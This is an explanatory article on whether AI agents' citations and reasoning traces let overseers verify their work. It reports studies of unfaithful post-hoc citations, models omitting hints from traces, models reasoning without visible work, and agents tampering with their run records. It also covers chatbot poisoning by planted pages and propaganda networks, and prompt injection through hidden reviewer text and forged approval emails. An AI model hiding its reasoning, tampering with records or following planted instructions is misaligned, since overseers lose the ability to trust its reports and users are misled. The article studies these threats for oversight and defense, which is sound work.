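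The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time after planting. It cited them 100% of the time without planting, because the researchers had selected them for being cited, so the high rate after planting is not evidence of post-rationalization. If only citations for the right sentence count, the rate attributable to planting is 10.6% to 19.7%.

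The main results concern the on-topic passages that the model had not cited.

| Question set | Passages from | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

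Khan and Bhuyan sum this up as one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. Across the three Wikipedia sets, 145 of 1,123 citations were unfaithful, closer to one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan cannot explain the much lower rate on RAGTruth, where the passages are ordinary web text and the answers are longer, and they advise against quoting a rate from one collection as a property of a model.

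The drop from 57% to about 14% on the same question set is harder to interpret. The original figure was somewhat inflated because it counted only reruns that repeated the original statement. Counting all the other reruns as unchanged citations would have lowered it to between 36% and 40%. The rest of the gap could come from the model, the length of the planted phrase, or Cohere's pipeline, in which the model predicts which documents to cite before it writes the answer. Nobody has run the controlled version on Command R+.

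A moved citation is not necessarily a sign of post-rationalization, either. Adding "Heath Ledger plays the" to the cartoon passage gives it some of the claim's wording, and a model that has to answer from the passages might cite it to follow that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it occurs. The probe can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answers from memory and then carefully looks for a page that agrees would not change its citation because of four added words, so it would pass. The 14% therefore measures how often a model cites by surface wording, and the share of citations that played no part in the answer could be higher or lower.

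Still, a reader who checks the citation will find the claim's words in the edited passage, and may be reassured even though the passage did not influence the answer.

### Training on correct answers

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The agent attempts many questions, a program compares its final answers with reference answers, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a match. Relying on good evidence helps the agent answer correctly, so one might hope that this training also teaches it to cite what it used.

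Khan and Bhuyan tested this with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model. They subtracted the Qwen model's attributable rate from each agent's on each question set. The 12 differences ranged from −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, where a negative number means training reduced post-rationalization. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the original model. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

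This is probably because the rewards did not depend on citations. An agent that found the right answer received the same reward whether it cited the right passage or the wrong one.

These agents normally run several searches before they answer, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them all the same five passages and asked for one reply, so that differences in searching could not affect the comparison. This may have handicapped the agents. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would have searched again if it could. An agent that chooses its own pages might cite them more faithfully, and so might a much larger model or one whose developer rewards good citations. The four models tested have 7 billion parameters each, far fewer than Command R+.

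Khan and Bhuyan propose making the probe part of training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute because it requires no second model as a judge. But they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so an agent trained this way might only learn to discount the ends of passages.

### Inside a model that cites

The planting probe examines only the model's inputs and outputs. *How Do LLMs Cite?*, by Van Dort and Heuss, investigates which internal computations lead a model to add a citation. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and short factual questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?"

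The model answered each question twice. In one run its document contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in the other it contained a sentence of the same form about something else. The model was instructed to cite the document only if it used it, so after its answer it tended to write an opening bracket, the start of a citation, when the document was relevant and a full stop when it was not.

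Van Dort and Heuss then used activation patching. They took the numbers that one component of the network had computed in one run, copied them into the same place in the other run, and measured how far the preference for a bracket over a full stop moved:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. Suppose this difference is +3 with the relevant document and −5 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the difference to −1, the score is (−1 + 5) / (3 + 5), or 0.5, which means that component alone restores half of the tendency to cite.

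Van Dort and Heuss found that many components spread through the network contributed to citation, and that the model cited only when most of them were working. Disrupting one important component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, whereas restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

The process seems to begin with names. The first layer adds information to the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document, and this information passes to "Uganda" in the question. The question's text is identical in both runs, yet copying the internal numbers at that word from one run to the other was enough to switch the citation on or off. These numbers appear to encode that the name also occurs in the document. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences. Van Dort and Heuss had expected that representation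 to be central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. They suggest instead that a fairly shallow process determines whether the model cites the document, alongside the process that produces the answer.

The design of the test may partly explain this result. The irrelevant sentences had the same structure as the relevant ones and differed almost only in the names, so a model could tell the documents apart just by matching names. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. A model that only matches names would cite that document too. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they have not shown directly that the two processes are separate.

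The identified components do affect citations. On questions where the model had left out a warranted citation, strengthening the components by 20% restored more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Weakening them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Across the whole question set, however, strengthening them increased both warranted and unwarranted citations, so they control how often the model cites more than they indicate whether it used the document.

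The same adjustment carried over only weakly to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. The share of answers that cited all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, and an agent with that citation rate would be useless to an overseer. The weak result is also a reason for caution in generalizing from one small model with one short document. Commercial agents are much larger, read dozens of pages and often have special training in citation, and nobody knows whether they rely on the same shortcuts.

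### Removing a source

A more direct test is to remove a source and see whether the answer becomes less likely. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can calculate how probable the original answer is with and without a given source:

influence of a source = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except this one)

If the model answered Berlin from memory, removing the page about Berlin barely changes the probability, and the influence is close to zero.

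Testing every sentence of a long input one at a time is slow, so ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2024, removes random sets of sentences. It computes the probability of the original answer after each of a few dozen such removals, then fits an additive model in which each sentence's score is the fixed amount by which it raises or lowers the answer's log-odds. The fitting method pushes small scores to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The scores can help trace an attack, since a planted sentence that determined the answer should score high.

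Removing a source gives misleading results when sources overlap, such as when the model's answer depends on two pages that both state that the valve passed at 16 bar.

| Pages left in the input | Probability of answering "it passed at 16 bar" |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
| Page A only | 90% |
| Page B only | 90% |
| Neither | 20% |

Removing both page A and page B lowers the probability of the model's answer by 70 points, so the model relied on them. But removing either page alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one page at a time gives each an influence of zero. Removing pages at random works better because page B is already gone half the time when page A is removed. In those cases the probability drops by 70 points, and in the rest it doesn't drop, so page A's average influence is 35 points. The same is true of page B.

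But this credit shrinks quickly as more sources give the same information. If five pages give the same figure, removing one matters only when the other four are already gone, which happens in 1 random set out of 16. Each page then scores about 4 points, and a method that pushes small scores to zero may give all five a zero. (ContextCite uses log-odds rather than percentage points, but the problem is the same.) A claim that many sources independently confirm can therefore look like one the model made from memory. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to remove all five pages together. If the answer stays the same, the model probably knew it already.

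Wallat and colleagues' condition for altered sources lets a model fall back on other evidence, so an unchanged answer is not enough to call a citation unfaithful.

The opposite error occurs when the answer requires two pages together. If one page gives the valve's model number and another lists the test result for that model, removing either page leaves the agent unable to work out the answer, so each page appears to account for the whole effect.

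Later work eases some of these problems. AttriBoT (2024) performs the removal test with much less computation, partly by using a smaller model in place of the large one. SelfCite, by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues (2025), combines removal with the reverse test, which keeps only the cited text and checks whether the answer is still probable. In the valve example, page A would fail the removal test but pass the reverse test, since the probability stays at 90% with page A alone. SelfCite uses the combined result as a reward, a kind the RLVR agents lacked, so a model can learn to cite text that its answer depends on.

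*How Do LLMs Cite?* lists further drawbacks of methods like these: they often need a lot of computation, require full access to the model, and work with whole sentences, so they can miss subtler influences. Many commercial services do not reveal the probability of a given answer, so an outside overseer can do little except run the agent again and compare the results.

Testing a source's influence is harder with agents, because what they read early can shape what they search for later. Suppose an agent reads a web page that names a supplier, and all its later searches are about that supplier. Removing the page from the material used to write the final report may not change the report, because the later pages contain everything it needs. To see the page's influence, a researcher would have to rerun the agent from the start without it. Runs also differ by chance, so the researcher would need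 many repetitions to attribute a change to that page.

### Reasons missing from the trace

Removing pages does not show an overseer why the agent preferred one supplier to another. The reasoning trace is supposed to explain that preference, but a model can reach a decision one way and write down another, so it is also unclear whether the stated reasoning drove the decision.

Researchers test whether the stated reasoning drove a decision by giving a model a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether its trace mentions that reason. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Wallat and colleagues based their planting probe on this kind of experiment.

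Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and training rewards them when the answer is right. The researchers put a hint into each question, such as a user's opinion about the answer or a line of metadata that contained it. They then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer:

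faithfulness of the trace = traces that mention using the hint / answers that changed to the hinted option

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek R1 39%, and both scored lower on harder questions. When the hint came with a message that someone had obtained the answer without authorization, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%, although an overseer would want to know about it. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

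Chen's team also trained models on artificial tasks that rewarded choosing a marked wrong answer. The trained models chose it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces.

A trace that contains nothing suspicious should reassure an overseer only slightly. Suppose that a hint like these determined 20 of 100 decisions, and that 25% of the traces for those 20 decisions mention it. Five traces then mention the hint. Of the other 95 decisions, the hint determined 15, or about 16%, so reading a trace that doesn't mention the hint lowers the overseer's estimate only from 20% to 16%. A trace that does mention it shows that the hint determined the decision.

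The hints resemble the injected instruction in the valve purchase because they push the model toward one option and require almost no thought to follow. But most of the hints were not hostile, the questions were multiple choice, and nobody had asked the models to report what influenced them. Developers have replaced both models several times since, so the percentages are out of date. The finding that a model can follow a cue without mentioning it has held up better.

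### Tasks that need written reasoning

A common objection to these experiments is that they made it too easy to leave something out, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. On a hard enough task, the model needs the trace as working memory, so what it writes there has to reflect the work. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of researchers from several organizations, made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called reading traces promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

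Some evidence supports the reply. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers had an AI monitor look for misbehavior in other models' work, and scored it by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it let through. By this measure, Ines, who catches 80% of corrupted purchases and accepts 80% of sound ones, scores 0.64, while Karl, who catches 95% but accepts only 51%, scores 0.48. A monitor that approves everything scores zero. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Misbehavior was also easier to detect when traces were longer.

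Models have also been poor at disguising their traces. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve problems while obeying a rule about the trace, such as reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules 2.7% of the time in its trace and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. Models had less control when the problem was harder or the reasoning longer, as one would expect if they need the trace to solve the problem. OpenAI took part in the study and called the result good in the title of its own account, published in March 2026.

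More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make traces useful are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

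AISI predicted something like this in its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which said that overseers would gradually lose the means of checking AI systems unless someone intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the changes have come faster than AISI anticipated.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes by measuring how well models reason without a trace and how well they control what a trace contains. Models that had learned to predict text better in their initial training could reason better without a trace, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. Both abilities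 are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor will do, but the researchers conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning was associated with less control over the trace, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time. The effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. A model that can control its trace also may not do so unprompted, so control could increase for a while before monitors perform any worse. The finding about initial training is more worrying for overseers, because developers are aiming for better prediction anyway.

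The issue became public in September 2026, when safety researchers noticed that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor. He had signed the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well their models can be monitored.

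The reply still holds for tasks that a model can't do without writing. AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. 凤凰网科技 also mentions that OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, and that these attempts were plainly visible in their traces. But fewer tasks now need written reasoning, and choosing among five valve suppliers probably never did. An agent that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without notes can also follow a hidden instruction to favor one supplier, then write a sensible comparison of prices and certificates. The buyer also tends to see less than the monitors in these studies did, since many products show only a summary of the trace. The buyer should stop the purchase if the summary mentions an instruction on the supplier's page, but the absence of a mention is very weak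 evidence that the page had no such instruction.

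## Planted sources and injected instructions

The planted certificate in the valve purchase would pass a link check, a support check and a test that removes the page and reruns the model. An injected instruction can change which supplier the agent picks, but it can also make the agent send a message or approve a payment. The agent may write no claim about those actions, and then there is nothing to cite.

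MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on citation manipulation. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) lists the entry's four categories: fabricated citations, substituted citations, faithfully cited poisoned sources, and authority bias. The planted certificate is a faithfully cited poisoned source. Guo also showed that a planted source can change an answer that is credited to a trusted source.

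### Pages written for chatbots

Planting a page can take very little work. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes a test by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, who put a page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists on his own website. Within about 20 minutes, he had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini describing him as a talented hot-dog eater. Hardly anyone searches for this topic, so his page had almost no competition. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, and the other chatbots occasionally noted that the claims might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying that the page was not satire, which seemed to be enough to convince them.

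Companies can do the same with product rankings. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, told the BBC that a firm can publish a list of the year's best waterproof shoes, put its own brand first, and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite it. The citation would be accurate because the page does rank the brand first.

State propaganda has produced the most data. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argue that the network publishes to influence AI models more than human readers. Working for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, they tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. According to the AI Incident Database, they put each claim to each chatbot in an innocent, a leading and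 a malign version, for 450 answers in all. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. Shumlianskyi (2025), in *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*, reports that seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles.

One prompt asked why Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He never did, because it was never available in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, often citing Pravda articles.

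NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots with prompts from its own database of false news claims. In the August 2025 round, six chatbots repeated a claim that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and several cited Pravda sites. The claim came from a fabricated report that imitated a real Romanian news outlet and included AI-generated audio of the politician's voice (TechBriefly, 2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that, since the previous year, chatbots had gained access to the web and were declining fewer questions. Both changes made them more useful but exposed them to more planted material. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time.

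### How the questions affect the rates

An audit called *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested NewsGuard's conclusion about Pravda and found much lower rates. In April 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Fourteen of those 34 were answers to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were answers to the questions based on Pravda stories, and none were answers to the questions about widely debunked claims.

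The researchers blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, so searches return whatever else exists. They found little evidence that Russia had successfully "groomed" the models by flooding the web. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim even though those answers had flagged it as disinformation.

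These two explanations are compatible, since a planted page is most likely to reach an answer when few other pages cover its topic. Germain deliberately chose a topic with little or nothing written about it. The difference between the explanations matters for policy, but an overseer sees the same citation in both cases.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, measured how the wording of a question affects the sources chatbots cite. Maristany de las Casas wrote a neutral, a biased and a malicious question on each of five topics related to the war in Ukraine, and published the full list. The neutral question on refugees asked how European states support them. The malicious one, written as if by a journalist, asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Four chatbots answered all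 15 questions in five languages. They cited Russian state media or other sites with ties to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Part of the increase may be because most of the malicious questions asked for examples, details or sources, and an answer with more links has more chances to include one of these sites. Only two of the links in the whole audit came from the Pravda network.

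Two audits from 2026 used harder material. The British think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organization under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers, and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of them, respectively.

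| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each in three styles | Repeated a false claim | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 10 on obscure claims, 3 on widely debunked ones | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Neutral, on the war in Ukraine | Cited a Russian state source | 11% |
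| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Malicious, on the same topics | Cited a Russian state source | 24% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one propaganda organization | Supported or amplified a claim | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeated a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |

These figures give little indication of how often an ordinary user meets planted material, and they don't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse. A chatbot can also cite a state outlet without repeating a falsehood. A comparison with web search is more informative about ordinary use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), based on an August 2026 test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. It also found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about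 as often as search results linked to them.

For many purchases, the results for obscure topics are more relevant than the low rates for neutral questions. A buyer may ask a neutral question about a small valve supplier, but few independent pages cover such a company, and most of the pages about it may be its own.

### When a visible source helps

GDI argues that citing even a hostile state's website need not be a problem if the answer clearly names the source and puts its claims in context, because the reader can then investigate. The audits partly support this. Researchers could count Pravda links only because the chatbots displayed them. In the Demos study, 31% of answers hid the origin of a claim, so readers had no source to look up.

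Showing the source helps overseers most when the claim rests on a single unfamiliar site. Anyone who opens Germain's page can see that it is his personal website and that he is praising his own hot-dog eating. If a buyer sees that a supplier's only certificate is on the site of a laboratory they have never heard of, they have an obvious reason to call the accreditation body.

Chatbots seldom raise this suspicion, so the reader has to. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim. Only one of them flagged the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented its story as one side of "conflicting reports". DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that chatbots did not mention the network's links to Russia even when they cited reports that proved those links.

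A visible source helps much less if planted material has reached a page that people trust. DFRLab found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda sites as references. If a chatbot repeats a claim from one of those Wikipedia articles, it cites Wikipedia, and the reader would have to follow the article's footnote to find the Pravda site. Reposting can also hide where an article came from. Maristany de las Casas describes an article by RT, a Russian state outlet under EU sanctions, that an Azerbaijani site had republished. ChatGPT cited the copy in three languages, next to verified sources on the same subject. A reader who distrusts RT would not have seen its name in the web address, and the verified sources made the article look authoritative.

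Several planted pages that agree are even harder to judge, because agreement between sources is normally a good reason to believe a claim. Suppose a buyer thinks a page is four times as likely to report a pass at 16 bar if the valve passed as if it didn't. Starting from even odds, one such page raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three pages by independent testers raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if the supplier wrote all three, the extra pages add nothing, and the buyer should be at most 80% confident. A buyer who assumes the pages are independent will estimate the risk of error at about 2% when it is at least 20%. Opening all three links won't correct this, since each page does report a pass. The buyer needs to find out who produced the pages, and a citation usually gives only a title and an address.

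### Influence that leaves no citation

Citations also don't show what an agent left out. The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden text in their papers telling AI reviewers to be positive. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to review an online paper that contained such text. The review strongly recommended acceptance and pointed to the paper's theoretical contributions and key findings. An editor could find each of these in the paper. But the hidden text had also told the model not to mention any weaknesses, and checking the citations wouldn't reveal criticisms omitted for that reason.

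The gap is wider for actions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. If the approval is invented and the agent believes it, the company loses money, and the agent may report only that it dealt with the morning's email.

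If the agent had to cite a reason for the refund, it would cite the email, which exists, contains the claim that the department head approved, and caused the payment. The planted certificate case is similar, except that it involved a recommendation instead of a payment. To catch the problem, the overseer would have to ask the department head, preferably before the payment is made.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two filters for injected instructions on pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either falsely claimed that the agent had authority to act or made an ordinary request. The filters could barely distinguish them, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, process the emails for a user who had asked only for a summary. It sent a reply in 54% of cases with the false claim and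 50% without it. The claim made little difference, and the main problem was that the model often did more than the user asked.

They doubt that any fixed rule can solve this, because a rule to ignore every claim of approval in an email would also exclude genuine ones, while a rule to accept them would let in forgeries. That argument applies when the agent has only the email to go on. A company could give its agent access to a register of approvals that outsiders cannot edit, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

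An overseer therefore needs a record of what supports each claim and who authorized each action. A link to the user's own request would show authorization better than a link to a web page. A log of the agent's tool calls shows that the agent sent a payment, but not whether the instruction came from the user or from an email.

### Tracing a bad output to its cause

Once someone knows an output is wrong, an investigator can search the model's input for the text that caused it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, built a tool for this. Testing every combination of passages would take far too long, so the tool narrows the search in stages.

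Suppose the input has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five most influential. TracLLM keeps halving the input until it has more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25. It scores each group's influence on the wrong output, keeps the top five and splits each in half. It then scores these ten groups, keeps the top five again, and continues until each group is a single passage. This takes six rounds and at most 58 scores, though each score can require many runs of the model.

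TracLLM runs this search with three measures of influence and keeps each passage's highest score. The first measure is how probable the output is when the model is given only that group, and the second is how much the probability drops when the group is removed. For the third, the tool adds the groups to the input one by one in random order and records how much each raises the probability. It averages only the largest 20% of these increases, because a passage that works together with another has no effect until the other is present.

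AttnTrace, by an overlapping team at the same university, is faster because it measures influence using the attention weights that a language model computes as it writes. These weights determine how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. AttnTrace averages the weights of the five tokens in each passage that received the most attention. Using all the tokens works less well, because attention concentrates on a few of them, such as periods. If several passages push the model toward the same answer, the attention is split among them, so each looks less important than it is. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

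Both teams planted five false passages among the 50 that Llama-3.1-8B received with a question, or inserted an instruction five times into documents that averaged 10,000 to 18,000 words. Each tool had to select five passages. The ranges in the table cover three sets of questions for each attack.

| Method | False passages found | Time | Passages with instructions found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
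| Removing one passage at a time | 24–34% | 19–33 s | 13–18% | 182–464 s |
| TracLLM | 79–89% | 96–144 s | 77–84% | 359–645 s |
| AttnTrace | 89–96% | 6–9 s | 78–85% | 19–44 s |

Removing one passage at a time works poorly because the other four still lead to the wrong answer. The tools' results for instructions are better than they look. Some instructions spanned two passages, so there were often more than five passages to find, and at least 94% of the passages the tools flagged did contain part of an instruction.

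When the input contained only one false passage, TracLLM flagged it 92% of the time. But it still flagged five passages, so at least four were false alarms, and the investigator would have to read all five. Deleting the flagged passages is a useful check. In a test with three false passages per question, this reduced the share of questions that got the attacker's answer from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% without any attack.

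An investigator could also ask the model which passages led to its answer. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, it named 78% to 88% of the false passages but only 54% to 66% of those with injected instructions. It named only 37% to 55% of the false passages when they also contained a request not to cite them, so whoever plants a source can also influence whether the model reports using it.

Both tools can examine commercial models whose internals are not public. TracLLM compares the wording of the outputs, while AttnTrace has a small open model read the input and output and uses that model's attention. For outputs from GPT-5, AttnTrace found 92% of the passages with injected instructions. However, it identifies the passages that the small model connects with the output, and GPT-5 may have used others.

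Neither tool can detect that an output is wrong. Wang and colleagues assume that a user, a fact-checking system or a developer has already found the wrong answer, and AttnTrace makes the same assumption. Given a sound output, the tools would still name five influential passages, because they rank passages by influence and don't assess whether they are true. An honest certificate that determined a good purchase would top the list, just as a planted one would for a bad purchase. Running the tools on every output would also be slow. They have to trace a long report one statement at a time, so at two minutes per statement, TracLLM would take 100 minutes to trace 50 statements.

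Tracing can still help detect injected instructions. Wang and colleagues combined AttnTrace with DataSentinel, a detector of such instructions. On its own, DataSentinel flagged every long input as malicious, clean or not, so its d' was zero. When it examined only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked most influential, its false-alarm rate fell to 6%, and it caught between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the type. For the basic attack, 80% were caught and d' was about 2.4. This method would work for the supplier's page with invisible text, if that text was among the three passages, but not for the planted certificate.

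## Automation bias, trust and how often people check citations

A buyer can expose the missing certificate with one click. The argument for citations assumes that overseers open the source and read it, but research on automated advice gives reasons to doubt this. Much of that research comes from medicine, where a doctor given a suggested diagnosis is in a similar position to a buyer given a recommended supplier.

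### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, as when a buyer orders the valve with the planted certificate. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not point it out, as when a buyer overlooks a safety recall that the agent's report left out.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have.

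Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to make the system seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

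These results give a rough hit rate and false-alarm rate for rejecting bad advice. The hit rate is how often readers gave the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong, and the false-alarm rate is how often they departed from the suggestion when it was right.

| Experience | Rejected a right suggestion | Corrected a wrong suggestion | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
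| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

By this measure, the inexperienced readers could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones at all. The true d' values may be somewhat higher, because the table doesn't count a hit when a reader rejects a wrong suggestion but then chooses another wrong rating.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the experiment's AI product was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in hospitals.

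Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. When the AI system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

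Errors of omission can be just as large. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed readers looking less often and for less time at the cancers the AI had missed. The researchers chose the cases to include many AI errors, so this experiment also can't show how common such misses are.

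People may follow bad advice from other people as readily as from AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

AI advice can still improve doctors' results overall. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. A system that is usually right can improve average results even if its users catch few of its mistakes.

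### Training and explanations

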